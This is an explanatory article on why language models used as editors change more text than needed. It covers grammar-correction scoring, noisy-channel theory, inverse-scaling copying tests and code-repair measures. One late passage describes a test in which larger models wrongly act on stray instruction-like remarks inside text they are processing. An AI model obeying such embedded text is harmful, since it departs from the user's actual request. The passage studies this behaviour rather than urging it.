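# Over-correction by large language models used as editors, and when smaller models do better

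## What over-correction is and how it is measured

Over-correction happens when an editor changes parts of a text or program that were already acceptable for the task. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often do this when a user asks them to correct something and says little about what to leave alone. Some of the extra changes are harmless, and many readers like them, but others change the writer's meaning or break working code. Over-correction also makes models harder to rank, since it can let a smaller model score above a larger one.

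One sentence is enough to show the problem. A learner of English wrote, "From this scope, social media has shorten our distance." The sentence comes from Sakaguchi, Napoles and colleagues, in *Reassessing the Goals of Grammatical Error Correction*, and it contains one plain grammatical error, *shorten* for *shortened*. Three editors might return three different things:

| Output | Sentence |
|---|---|
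| Minimal edit | From this scope, social media has shortened our distance. |
| Fluency edit | From this perspective, social media has shortened the distance between us. |
| Unchanged copy | From this scope, social media has shorten our distance. |

A minimal edit is the smallest change that removes an error. A fluency edit makes the text read more naturally, whether or not it contained an error. Whether the fluent version over-corrects depends on the request. Replacing *scope* with *perspective* is an over-correction if a teacher wanted only the grammar fixed, since *scope* broke no rule, but not if the learner wanted to sound like a native speaker. In that case, the minimal edit changes too little. The unchanged copy satisfies neither request here, but it would be the right answer for a sentence with nothing wrong in it.

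Sakaguchi and colleagues think correction should aim for the fluent version, and they have evidence that readers agree. They had people correct the same learner essays under two instructions. People made about two changes a sentence when asked for the fewest that would make it grammatical. When asked to make the sentences look as if a native speaker had written them, experts made about four changes a sentence and paid online workers about seven. Other readers ranked both sets of fluent rewrites above the minimal corrections.

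Davis, Caines and colleagues (2024) explain in *Prompting open-source and commercial language models for grammatical error correction* that guidelines for annotating learners' essays ask for small edits, so that learners find out how to correct what they were trying to say. A rewrite shows them how to say something else, which may discourage them, though it can still be the right choice for other users.

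The example also makes the two kinds of edit look more distinct than they are. *JFLEG* (Napoles, Sakaguchi and Tetreault, 2017) provides four fluent corrections for each of 1,511 learner sentences. It classes a change to one or two words that fixes an immediate error as a minimal edit, and the reordering or rewriting of a clause as a fluency edit. Yet the people writing the fluent corrections were also told to be conservative and keep the original wording where possible. And some sentences are so garbled that a minimal edit barely helps. One example in the paper becomes "people are dragged to buy it", which is grammatical but still odd.

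Researchers also define over-correction slightly differently. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) uses the term for any failure to keep to minimal edits. Zhan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *JELV*, use it only for changes to text that was already correct. An extensive rewrite of a clause with one real error is over-correction under the first definition, but only partly so under the second.

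In programming, *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) uses the term over-editing for a repair that works but changes more code than the smallest fix required. The paper excludes tasks such as reorganising a program or adding a feature, where a broad rewrite is intended.

### Models, prompts and size

A language model is a program that estimates which token, meaning a word or a piece of one, is likely to come next in a text. It writes by adding a token and repeating the calculation. Developers train it on a very large body of text, which adjusts its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its predictions. Model size usually means the number of parameters. Zhu and colleagues tested one family of coding models that ranges from half a billion to 32 billion parameters. Companies often don't disclose the size of their commercial models, so studies of those models tend to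 compare a company's strongest product with its cheaper one as a rough substitute for comparing sizes.

A model with only this training continues text, so it may respond to a faulty sentence by writing a similar one. Instruction tuning is further training that makes the model follow requests, so a user can type "correct this" and get a correction.

A bare prompt is a short request with no examples and no limits on what the model may change. Karpo and Chernodub (2026), in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, give "Correct the grammatical errors" as a typical case. They describe models responding to such prompts by swapping synonyms and rephrasing clauses in sentences that were already well formed. More precise prompts state the limits, such as one Davis and colleagues tried that includes the line "Do not rephrase parts of the sentence that are already grammatical."

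A prompt can also show what the user wants through worked examples, which are pairs of input and output placed before the real task. This is called few-shot prompting. One pair might correct "Alice have a cat" to "Alice has a cat". A pair with identical input and output shows that the model may leave text unchanged. A zero-shot prompt contains no examples, though it may still contain detailed rules. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out its reasoning before answering.

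Larger models do better on most tasks. Inverse scaling is the opposite pattern, in which performance falls as models get larger or as developers train them with more computation. If performance recovers at still larger sizes, the curve is U-shaped. One small model beating one large model does not establish inverse scaling, because the two may also differ in training data and tuning. A trend across several sizes of the same model family is much better evidence.

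### Counting right and wrong changes

In most tests of grammar correction, an annotator first corrects a set of learner essays. Software then compares each change the model made to the same essays with the annotator's corrections, which are called the reference. Precision (P) is the share of the model's changes that match the reference, and recall (R) is the share of the reference corrections that the model also made.

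Ng, Wu and colleagues (2014), in *The CoNLL-2014 Shared Task on Grammatical Error Correction*, a competition whose test essays are still in use, work through a small case. A learner's sentence needs three corrections, and a system makes one of them and touches nothing else. Its precision is 1, since its only change was right, and its recall is 1/3. To get a single figure, the organisers combined the two:

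F0.5 = 1.25PR / (0.25P + R)

For the small case this gives 5/7, or about 0.71. That is high for an editor that missed two errors out of three, because the score is designed to favour precision over recall, as the 0.5 in its name indicates.

To see how much the choice matters, suppose a longer text has 10 errors. Editor A fixes 8 of them and makes 12 other changes. Editor B fixes 5 and makes 1 other change.

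| | Errors fixed | Other changes | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editor A | 8 of 10 | 12 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Editor B | 5 of 10 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.74 |

Editor A found more of the errors but loses by a wide margin because F0.5 penalises needless changes more heavily than missed errors. Written in counts, F0.5 = 1.25 × errors fixed / (1.25 × errors fixed + 0.25 × errors missed + other changes). For a given number of errors fixed, one needless change therefore lowers the score as much as four missed errors. Under F2, which favours recall as strongly as F0.5 favours precision, Editor A wins by 0.67 to 0.54. If A is a large model and B a small one, which is the better editor depends on how heavily needless changes are penalised relative to missed errors.

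Ng and colleagues had scored the previous year's competition with F1, which weights precision and recall equally. They explain the switch by saying that people stop trusting a grammar checker that proposes wrong corrections, and that missing an error is less bad than introducing one. Incorrect feedback can also mislead students about the rules themselves, as Labib, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction*, and learners have difficulty noticing when the feedback is wrong.

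The formula gives extreme caution a low score. One team in the 2014 competition was right in 70% of its changes but corrected under 2% of the errors, and its F0.5 was about 0.08. An editor that returns a faulty text untouched scores zero, and so does one that makes thirty changes, all of them wrong. Sakaguchi and colleagues relay the objection that the standard scoring software therefore doesn't distinguish between making no changes and making only harmful ones.

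### When the reference is too narrow

All of these figures depend on the reference containing the right answer, but there is usually more than one. Sakaguchi and colleagues give a learner's sentence that begins "As the development of the technology". An editor could correctly write either "With the development of technology" or "As technology develops". If the annotator chose one, the scoring software penalizes the other twice, as a needless change and as a missed error.

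This may have lowered Editor A's score. Suppose A did fix the two errors it seemed to miss, but in words that the reference lacks. Then it fixed every error in the text, 10 of its 20 changes were right instead of 8, and its F0.5 should have been 0.56 instead of 0.44. A would still score below Editor B because its other ten changes were needless, but part of the gap would have come from the reference.

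In *Inherent Biases in Reference-based Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction and Text Simplification*, Choshen and Abend (2018) tried to measure the size of the effect. They had online workers correct 52 short learner sentences, with instructions to change only what was necessary, and then estimated statistically how many other corrections people would have produced. The average was more than 1,000 per sentence. Most of these are rare, but separate judges found even the least common valid 78% of the time. Choshen and Abend then simulated a perfect corrector, one that always produces a correction some person would have made. It scored an F0.5 of 0.42 against two references per sentence.

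Human annotators score no better against each other. Two native speakers corrected the essays for the 2014 competition, and when Ng and colleagues scored each annotator's corrections against the other's, they got 0.45 and 0.39. Teams could also propose alternative answers, which the same two annotators judged. Including the alternatives raised every team's score and reversed the order of the top two teams. Ng and colleagues still advise later researchers to score without the alternatives, because the teams that had proposed them tended to gain the most.

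This bias favors cautious editors over bold ones. Suppose an editor is 80% sure a phrase is wrong and has a 70% chance of producing a valid correction. If the reference lists every valid correction, the editor should make the change, because it has a 70% chance of credit for doing so and only a 20% chance that the phrase was already fine. But if the reference lists only a quarter of the valid corrections, the chance of credit for a change drops to 17.5%, and the editor does better by leaving the phrase alone. Choshen and Abend derive this condition in general form and conclude that such scoring rewards systems for not correcting, especially where an error has many good corrections, as with word choice. A low F0.5 for a model that edits freely therefore reflects both real over-correction and valid edits missing from the reference.

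Labib and colleagues examined 1,730 corrections in which a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, further trained on learner essays, differed from the reference. Two other language models judged each correction, and people settled their disagreements. The model's correction was judged better in 36% of cases, the reference in 26%, and the two equally good in 38%. So roughly three quarters of the apparent mistakes were judged at least as good as the reference, which is a reason to put less trust in small differences between scores. The result is weaker evidence in defence of a model that has only been given a prompt, because this one had already learned from annotators' corrections how much to change. Even when a judge finds a new wording as good as the old one, the change may have been unnecessary.

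Zhan and colleagues try to separate the two. Changes that don't match the reference first go through a trained classifier, and those classified as valid count as correct. They divide the rest into changes to faulty text and changes to text that was already correct, and each group can carry its own penalty. This division is sensible, but they treat an edit as valid if it makes the sentence more fluent. A fluent rewording of a correct sentence can therefore count as a success, even though a user who wanted only the errors fixed would object to it. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) notes that comparison with a reference can penalise valid rewrites, while fluency alone is poor evidence that a correction was good.

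### Measures for programs

Code offers a way around some of this, because a researcher can begin with a program that works, break it in one small place, and ask a model to mend it. The smallest known repair is then the reversal of the damage. Zhu and colleagues use this to define excess edit distance. They count the fewest tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the broken program into the model's version, and divide by the length of the longer of the two. They do the same for the known repair and subtract:

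excess edit distance = distance(model's version, broken program) − distance(known repair, broken program)

Say the broken function has 100 tokens and the known repair replaces one of them, a distance of 0.01. A model that makes the same replacement has an excess of zero. A model that returns 150 tokens, 60 changes away from the broken function, has a distance of 0.40 (60/150) and an excess of 0.39. Zhu and colleagues generally calculate the excess only for repairs that pass the program's tests, so a model gets no credit for making few changes if it fails to fix the function. The excess tracks which repairs developers find easier to review, but a correct repair that takes a different approach from the known one will also raise it.

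Edit distance measures how much a model changed, but not whether the changes did harm. *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon, 2026) measures the effect of edits with two probabilities. The repair rate is the chance that an edit makes a faulty program correct, and the damage rate is the chance that an edit makes a correct program faulty. A program counts as correct only if it passes every hidden test within the time limit.

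The repair and damage rates have to be read together with the share of inputs that were faulty to begin with. If an editor with a repair rate of 60% and a damage rate of 10% is given 1,000 programs, of which 100 are faulty, it will fix about 60 and break about 90. Precision and recall on a set of essays full of errors would not reveal this problem, because those essays contain so little text that the editor should leave unchanged. The damage rate also misses unnecessary rewrites that pass the tests, even when a model has rewritten an entire working function.

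## Why a stronger model might change more: the theoretical explanations

The share of faulty text matters to the editor as well as to the scorer. An editor who expects one word in twenty to be a mistake should change more than one who expects one in a thousand. The noisy-channel model, used in spelling correction since about 1990, expresses this as a formula. Under this formula, a better language model could change more than a worse one, but it could also change less.

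### The noisy-channel model

The noisy-channel model treats the text on the page as a garbled copy of what the writer intended, as if it had come down a bad telephone line. Call the observed text x and a possible intended text w. By Bayes' rule,

P(w | x) = P(x | w) × P(w) / P(x)

P(w) is the prior, which is how likely anyone is to intend w in the first place. P(x | w) is the error model, which is how likely w is to come out as x. P(x) is the same for every candidate, so an editor comparing candidates can ignore it:

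P(w | x) ∝ P(x | w) × P(w)

One of the candidates is always the text as it stands. Dividing the score for an alternative by the score for the original gives the odds in favor of making the change:

odds for changing = (prior of the alternative / prior of the original) × (chance of the slip / chance of writing the original correctly)

The last number is close to 1, so the examples below mostly leave it out.

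Kernighan, Church and Gale (1990), in *A Spelling Correction Program Based on a Noisy Channel Model*, applied this to words that an existing spell checker had rejected. Their prior was based on how often each word appeared in 44 million words of news, and their error model used counts of dropped, added, swapped and substituted letters. They tested the program on 329 words for which human judges had agreed on one of two corrections. It agreed with the judges 87% of the time, compared with 80% without the prior and 75% without the error model.

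In the textbook chapter *Spelling Correction and the Noisy Channel*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) consider the typed phrase "two of thew". *Thew* is a real word meaning muscular strength, but it may be a slip for *the*, which is nearly five million times as likely after "two of". The chance of typing *thew* for *the* is only 0.000007, but if one word in twenty is a typo, the odds still favor the change by about 35 to 1. They point out that a low enough error rate would favor keeping *thew*. If the chance of each slip falls in proportion to the overall rate, the break-even point is roughly one typo in 670 words.

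They also say that the basic method over-corrects, replacing rare words such as names with common ones. More conservative spell checkers therefore make a change only when it scores higher than the original by a set margin.

### How a larger model could change more, or less

Suppose a short story contains the line "The wind was lowing over the hill." The writer means that the wind sounds like cattle, but *lowing* could also be *blowing* with a letter missing. Suppose also that a smaller model considers *blowing* 100 times as probable as *lowing* here, while a larger model, which has learned more about what people usually write about wind, considers it 10,000 times as probable. If a writer who means *blowing* has a 0.001 chance of typing *lowing*, the odds that *blowing* was intended are 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 for the smaller model and 10,000 × 0.001 = 10 for the larger one, so only the larger model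 changes the word.

Now add worked examples to the prompt, nearly all of them clean sentences returned as they were. Suppose that these bring the assumed chance of the slip down to 0.00001:

| Assumed chance of the slip | Smaller model's odds for changing | Larger model's odds for changing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 (leaves it) | 10 (changes it) |
| 0.00001 | 0.001 (leaves it) | 0.1 (leaves it) |

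The numbers are invented, but they show how the same pair of models could differ under a bare prompt and agree under a better one.

The larger model may be right to make the change in the top row. Odds of 10 to 1 mean that the change would be right ten times out of eleven, if both numbers behind those odds are accurate. Over-correction becomes systematic when they are inaccurate, either because the text has fewer errors than the model estimates or because this writer uses rare words more often than most. Over-correction also depends on how much harm a needless change does. An editor that required odds of 20 to 1 would leave *lowing* unchanged in every cell of the table.

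A different subject can reverse the result, as in "The cattle were lowing over the hill." A small model trained on few examples of the verb might still give *blowing* 10,000 times the probability of *lowing*, and change a correct word. A larger model that associates cattle with lowing might make *lowing* 50 times as likely as *blowing*, so the odds in favor of a change would be 0.02 × 0.001, or 0.00002.

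Jurafsky and Martin give a real example of a better prior correcting a typo to a rarer word. A newspaper described a performer as a "stellar and versatile acress". Using word frequencies alone, the noisy-channel model ranks *across* narrowly above *actress*. When the prior accounts for the neighboring words, *actress* becomes 210 times as likely as *across*, and the model ranks it first by a wide margin.

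So a larger model may be more confident that an odd word is wrong, but it is also better at recognizing when an odd word is right. The formula doesn't determine which effect is bigger.

### A Chinese spelling corrector built on the formula

Chinese spelling offers a fairly direct test, because most people type Chinese by pronunciation and often select a wrong character that sounds like the right one. *A Simple yet Effective Training-free Prompt-free Approach to Chinese Spelling Correction* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) combines a modern language model with an explicit error model. The language model receives neither instructions nor the faulty sentence. It supplies only the prior, as probabilities for each next piece of the corrected sentence.

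The error model assigns a probability of 0.962 to an intended character appearing as itself, 0.023 to a character with the same pronunciation, 0.008 to one with a similar pronunciation, 0.004 to one with a similar shape, and 0.003 to an unrelated character. The program multiplies the prior by the error model's probability as it builds the sentence, keeping the eight best partial versions at each step. It also favours longer tokens, because otherwise it would tend to choose single characters over the common words that language models predict well.

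Even so, it over-corrected. One sentence begins "Xiaoming wants to go to" and ends with Suzhou, a city in Anhui province. A more famous city in Jiangsu province is also called Suzhou, but its first character and tone are different. The language model gave the famous city a probability of 0.0039 and the one in the sentence 0.000003, a ratio of 1,300 to 1. If the two names count as having the same pronunciation, the odds for the change are 1,300 × 0.023 / 0.962, or about 31 to 1, so the correct city is replaced with the wrong one.

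To remedy this, Zhou and colleagues give the error model more weight, up to double, when the language model is unsure what comes next. It is unsure after "wants to go to" because many places could follow. Fully doubling the weight squares the slip's ratio of 0.024, which lowers the odds to about 0.74, so the original city stays.

They also tried a 7-billion-parameter model without an error model, letting it choose the most likely character from those that looked or sounded like the original. It changed 90% of the correct sentences in a set of learners' writing and 96% of those from novels, while the full method changed 8% and 14%, respectively. Fluency alone is a poor guide to what needs correcting, even when the only permitted changes are to similar characters. *Mixture of Small and Large Models for Chinese Spelling Check* (2025) reports a similar but milder effect. Removing the error model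 and the extra weighting from its system lowered precision more than recall.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Training-free LLM-based Approach to General Chinese Character Error Correction*, extended the method to missing and extra characters. They also brought the prompt back. The score for a possible correction y of a sentence x is now

score(y) = log P(y | prompt containing x) + log P(y) − distance(x, y)

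One language model supplies both probabilities, the first as an editor given the original sentence and the second by scoring fluency alone. The distance serves as the error model, with a small penalty for substituting a same-sounding character and larger ones for insertions and deletions. The full version keeps the extra weighting for uncertainty.

The results below are F1 scores. The prompted models saw ten worked examples, half of them correct sentences.

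| System | Wrong characters only | Also missing and extra characters |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, prompted | 38.4 | 32.5 |
| 14 billion parameters, full method | 65.3 | 57.4 |
| DeepSeek V3, 671 billion parameters, prompted | 63.4 | 54.6 |

With no further training, the method brings the 14-billion-parameter model level with DeepSeek V3, which is nearly 50 times its size. The table shows that the smaller model had much more relevant knowledge than its prompted answers revealed. The comparison is somewhat uneven, though, because Zhou and colleagues searched over several candidate sentences for the small model but took a single output from DeepSeek V3. They also didn't apply the method to a model as large as DeepSeek V3, so the table doesn't show that a small model is as good as a large one when both get the same help.

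The method is also limited in practice because it needs the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. Allowing more kinds of edit also created new ways to over-correct. On a test whose only errors were wrong characters, precision fell from 72% to 68% when the method could insert and delete characters as well as substitute them. In one case it added an optional character to a correct sentence, perhaps making it slightly smoother.

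### Four explanations for over-correction by larger models

An ordinary chatbot generates its answer directly from the request, without a separate error model. Researchers have suggested several reasons why a larger one might change more of the text.

One explanation is a strong prior. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, report on a public contest to find tasks that larger models do worse, including a copying task called Resisting Correction. A model draws on both its training text and its prompt, and the two conflict when the prompt contains something unlikely in the training text, such as a misquoted proverb. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on what they learned in training, so they restore the usual wording.

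The claim about larger models is the weak point, because they are also better at using what is in the prompt. In the first Chinese study, Zhou and colleagues changed the size of the language model while holding the error model fixed. In one model family, the program changed 10% of correct learner sentences at both 0.5 billion and 32 billion parameters, while the share of correct sentences it changed in novels fell from 22% to 19%. In another family, going from 1.8 billion to 20 billion parameters lowered the share from 12% to 8% for learner sentences and from 23% to 15% for novels. A much cruder model, which predicts each item from the previous four, changed 66% of the correct sentences from novels. A better prior therefore doesn't produce more over-correction by itself, at least for single Chinese characters. Larger models might still over-correct more when they have to estimate the chance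 of an error from a prompt.

Another explanation is that a request to "correct" something implies that it contains a fault. People mostly ask for corrections to text that needs them, so a model that has learned this will assume a high error rate. The problem is older than language models. Kernighan and colleagues' program received only words that the spell checker had rejected, and it had no option to leave a word alone. In a sample of 564 such words, judges thought the writer had meant the original about 20% of the time.

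If this explanation is right, a model should become more cautious when it has evidence that the text is mostly clean, which training can supply. In *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction*, Staruch, Graliński and Dzienisiewicz (2025) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on datasets in which different shares of the sentences contained errors. As that share fell from 100% to about 40%, precision rose from 61% to 71% and recall fell from 59% to 53%.

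A finding by Karpo and Chernodub fits less well with the idea that models act on an assumed error rate. Models made fewer changes when they received several uncorrected learner sentences at once. Most such sentences contain errors, so a batch of them should have raised the assumed rate and led to more changes. Karpo and Chernodub offer another hypothesis, that a model has limited attention to spread over its input, so a longer input leaves less for each sentence.

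A third candidate is post-training, the training a model gets after it has learned to predict text, which includes instruction tuning. If people or automatic tests reward a good final result and nothing penalizes unnecessary changes, a model can learn that rewriting is a safe way to score well. Readers' preference for fluent rewrites over minimal corrections would strengthen this tendency. *QiMeng-PRepair* (2026) shows this happening in code repair. When a model was trained with a reward that depended only on whether the repair was correct, its repairs became more accurate as training went on, but its edits also became much larger.

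Zhou and colleagues' second study tested their text-correction method using the same model with and without instruction tuning. With a short prompt, the method's precision on one test was 68% without tuning and 58% with it. A more detailed prompt, which asked for as few changes as possible and for correct sentences to be left unchanged, raised the tuned version's precision to 67%. Instruction tuning seems to have made the model depend more on being told what to leave alone. However, the model was only one part of a larger scoring system, so the gap might be different for a chatbot working alone.

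The last explanation is that a larger model does an easier task well instead of the one it was given. McKenzie and colleagues give the example of rounding 93786.33378597 to two significant digits. The right answer is 94000, but some larger models consistently chose 93786.33, which is correctly rounded to two decimal places. In their account, a small model can do neither task and answers more or less at random. A larger one masters the easier task and gets consistently wrong answers. A still larger one may master the real task, so that performance recovers.

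In editing, the real task would be to fix only the errors, and the easier one would be to rewrite the text well. Rewriting would be easier, despite involving more changes, because language models spend most of their training learning to produce fluent text, whereas a minimal edit requires a decision about every phrase that is clumsy but acceptable. The over-editing that Zhu and colleagues describe may be similar, since a model that has found the bug may still add defensive checks or change nearby behavior. On this account, a small model can look restrained because it can't produce a convincing rewrite.

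The explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Larger models | Instruction tuning | Worked examples | Clean inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong prior | Change more, mainly where the wording is unusual | Not needed for the effect | Help if they make errors seem rare | Ordinary sentences are safe, but rare words and names are not |
| The request implies a fault | Change more only if they infer more from the request | Probably makes it worse under a bare prompt | Unchanged pairs help most | Suffer most, since the assumption is wrong |
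| Post-training rewards improvement | No trend without post-training | Is the cause, if it rewards rewrites | Help partly, against an ingrained habit | Get rewritten even when the wording is ordinary |
| A different, easier task | Get worse, then recover | Helps if it teaches the intended task | Help a lot once they make the task clear | Come back polished |

More than one of these explanations could apply to the same model. In terms of the formula, a strong prior raises the first ratio, and a request that implies a fault raises the assumed chance of a slip. Post-training can lower the odds a model requires before it makes a change. A model doing a different task isn't estimating what the writer intended, so better estimates of the error rate wouldn't restrain it, but a clearer instruction might.

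Telling these explanations apart requires testing several sizes of one model family, with and without instruction tuning, on clean text that includes both ordinary and unusual wording.

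## Copying tests and other comparisons across model sizes

Copying is a good test of these explanations because, when a model is told to repeat a text, every change is an over-correction, and nobody has to judge whether it was an improvement. The best-known copying test is Resisting Correction, from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest that McKenzie and colleagues ran. The contest covered several sizes of several model families, some with instruction tuning and some without.

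### Resisting Correction

The task has 7,344 prompts. Each one starts with an instruction to repeat the input, followed by a few examples of sentences repeated exactly. It ends with a sentence that has a small flaw, such as a typo, a plural in place of a singular, or one changed word in a famous quotation. One such sentence reads, "We suspect that larger language models will follow prios over directions."

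The prompt includes the start of the copy and stops just before the flaw. The scoring software then compares the probabilities the model gives to two continuations, here *prios* and *priors*. The model is right if it gives the faithful one the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. People who checked a sample of the prompts agreed with the official answer every time. This method works even for weak models that would ramble if they had to write the copy themselves, but it measures only a preference at a single word. A model that gives *priors* a 51% chance is marked wrong, just like one that gives it 99%, and the score doesn't show how many words either would change on a full page.

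Small models usually preferred the faithful copy, and models trained with more computation failed more often. The decline was steeper in OpenAI's FeedME series, which was further trained on sample outputs that people had rated highly, and in a set of Anthropic models further trained to maximize predicted human approval. McKenzie and colleagues found this surprising, since such training is supposed to make models better at following instructions. The Anthropic result needs some caution because those models had learned to expect a dialogue and the contest gave them plain text.

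The prompt never mentions correction, so the idea that a request to correct text implies a fault in it can't explain the decline. Post-training may have contributed, but it can't be the whole cause, because models without it also got worse. The remaining explanations are the strong prior and the easier task, and Resisting Correction provides little evidence to separate them. *Priors* is the right guess at what the writer meant, so choosing it would be correct if the task were to fix spelling, but the model was supposed to copy the text.

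The examples in the prompt may not have made the task clear. Both example sentences in the prompt that McKenzie and colleagues print are flawless, so a spelling corrector would return them unchanged, just as a copier would. Only the instruction to repeat distinguishes the two tasks. Further examples taken from the task itself are more informative because they show flawed sentences copied with their flaws. Adding up to 72 of these helped at first, but in all three model families tested this way, accuracy fell again at the two largest numbers of examples. McKenzie and colleagues do not explain why.

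A related task, Memo Trap, has 936 prompts that ask for an unusual version of something familiar. One asks for a quotation ending in *heavy* and gives its opening words, "Absence makes the heart grow". The model has to prefer *heavy* to *fonder*. Most model series got steadily worse with scale. GPT-4 scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model. Memo Trap is somewhat better evidence for a strong prior, because the prompt contains no mistake for the model to correct.

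### Partial recovery at larger sizes

The contest's largest model had 280 billion parameters. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the same eleven tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had 540 billion parameters and used about five times as much training computation. Only four tasks still showed inverse scaling. On six, the trend was U-shaped, with performance falling and then rising as models grew, and on the last, performance improved throughout. Adding one solved example to the prompt made the trends on those four tasks U-shaped or flat. A decline across the available models is therefore weak evidence that a larger model will do worse.

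The recovery on Resisting Correction was weaker than its place among Wei and colleagues' six U-shaped tasks suggests. Accuracy turned upward at the larger sizes in four model families (PaLM, Meta's OPT, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla), but only Chinchilla's largest model did better than its smallest. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the largest PaLM model still scored close to or below the smallest. Within a single training run, the accuracy of Anthropic's largest model also fell, rose, and then fell again near the end.

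These results come from older models. The newest is GPT-4, which corrected the spelling in at least one sentence it was supposed to repeat. The results show that copying can get worse with scale, but not that it does in current models.

### Larger models also copy more

The general form of the strong-prior explanation is that larger models rely more on their training and less on the prompt. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) provide evidence against this form in *Better and Worse with Scale*. They studied contextual entrainment, a model's tendency to favor a word simply because it has appeared in the prompt.

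They gave models factual statements to complete, such as "The capital of Germany is", with and without a short text in front. They measured how much adding the text raised the model's score for a wrong answer that appeared in the text. The score is a logit, the raw number from which a model calculates a token's probability. If nothing else changes, adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its odds by about 2.7.

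The table gives the average increase for the smallest and largest models in one family, Cerebras-GPT, with an example of each kind of text:

| Text in front | Wrong answer | 111 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| False: "The capital of Germany is Munich." | Munich | 9.69 | 2.30 |
| Related: "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris." | Paris | 7.06 | 3.90 |
| Random: "Calculator." | Calculator | 0.82 | 1.97 |

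By this measure, the largest model is about four times as resistant to false statements as the smallest, and about twice as prone to copy a random word. A false statement multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by about 16,000 in the smallest model and 10 in the largest. For a random word, the factor is about 2 in the smallest model and 7 in the largest. Both trends also appeared in a second model family, Pythia.

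So larger models don't simply pay less attention to the prompt. Kukreja and colleagues suggest that as models grow, they become more likely both to copy whatever has appeared and to suppress whatever conflicts with stored knowledge. A random word makes no claim that could conflict with that knowledge, so only the copying tendency affects it.

A narrower version of the strong-prior explanation could still be true. Larger models may override the prompt mainly where it contradicts something they have learned well, for example when it contains a misspelled common word or a misquoted proverb. If so, a large model used as an editor would over-correct text that is almost familiar, such as the name of the lesser-known Suzhou, but would be less likely to change a serial number that resembles nothing else. The study did not test this prediction. Its models had no instruction tuning, and they were asked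 to recall facts, not to copy sentences.

Newer models don't always follow a strong prior, either. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) tested whether eight models, including some of the leading ones, would correct false statements that came up during a routine task. They often didn't, with suppression rates between 19% and 90%, even though their internal activity indicated that they had detected the error. The user's apparent request can evidently outweigh a model's knowledge, which is roughly the opposite of what happened in *Resisting Correction*.

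### Exact copying by recent models

Recent models still make copying errors, but the best-documented ones have a different cause. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. One task was to copy strings made from two symbols, each string 128 to about 4,000 symbols long. Another was to convert a list of 200 to 500 measurements into a Python list. All three models failed on a substantial share of inputs well within the length they can process, and their accuracy often fell well below 50% on longer inputs.

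Wen and colleagues chose strings with many repeated stretches because they suspected that models keep their place partly by matching the last few symbols they wrote to the same sequence in the input. This fails when the sequence occurs in many places. Accuracy did fall as the strings became more repetitive. A strong prior is unlikely to have caused the errors, since a string of zeros and ones has no usual wording to restore.

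They blame the way models represent position. To test this, they built a model with 1.4 billion parameters that gives each token a row and a column instead of a single position number. After further training on copying, it was nearly perfect on one type of string that the leading models often got wrong. Qwen3-8B, a larger model with the usual design, still failed after training on the same data. The small model beat far larger ones because of its design and training, so this result isn't evidence that size does harm.

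Length is a problem even without repetition. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) explains that small slips accumulate, so the chance of a perfect copy falls exponentially with length. Suppose a model copies each token correctly 99.99% of the time and its errors are independent. It will reproduce a 1,000-token passage perfectly about 90% of the time, but a 10,000-token document only 37% of the time. An editor that writes out a whole document to fix a few errors runs this risk. A comparison of the two versions would count the slips as over-corrections, even though they did not come from a preference for better wording.

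*Inverse IFEval* (2025) includes a task closer to Resisting Correction. A model must go against its habit of spelling correctly to put typos into six listed adjectives in a passage, and it must change nothing else. Running this task on every size of one model family would update the 2023 result more directly than tests on strings of zeros and ones.

### Size comparisons outside editing

Smaller models have also done better on some recent tests that involve little or no copying. In *The Curse of Helpfulness*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) introduce DistractionIF, a test in which a model must translate, polish or otherwise process a text containing three stray remarks that look like instructions, such as a leftover note to output the result in a particular format. To pass, the model has to do the task, ignore all three remarks and keep the format intact.

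With step-by-step reasoning turned off, the pass rate in the Qwen3 family fell from 66% at 0.6 billion parameters to 38% at 235 billion. Su and colleagues attribute this to over-interpretation, meaning that larger models are more likely to treat part of the text as a request. This would be harmful when a model edits a draft that still has comments in it.

Turning reasoning on worsened results for the dense Qwen3 models, which have up to about 32 billion parameters, but improved them for the three mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The 235-billion-parameter model is a mixture-of-experts model, so the drop from 66% to 38% reflects a change of design as well as size.

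Su and colleagues also measured how unexpected bad and correct answers were under each model's predictions. Bad answers were 2.24 times as unexpected as correct ones for the smallest model, but only 1.30 times for the 32-billion-parameter model. The researchers take this as a sign that larger models are worse at telling the two apart. However, all the bad answers came from the family's largest model, and the other large models may predict them better simply because they write in a similar way. Training on 2,000 examples at least partly corrected the weakness, raising the 8-billion-parameter model's pass rate by 3 to 15.5 percentage points, depending on how the prompt was arranged.

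A simple limit in the prompt can also change the ranking. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, tested 31 models on 1,485 questions from five standard benchmarks. On 115 of the questions, or 7.7%, models with up to 10 billion parameters did better on average than models with at least 70 billion. Larger models did better on 48%. Hakim then gave the 115 questions to seven models again, with and without a strict length limit, such as 50 words for a mathematics problem. The table gives the smaller models' lead in percentage points, with a minus sign where the larger models led:

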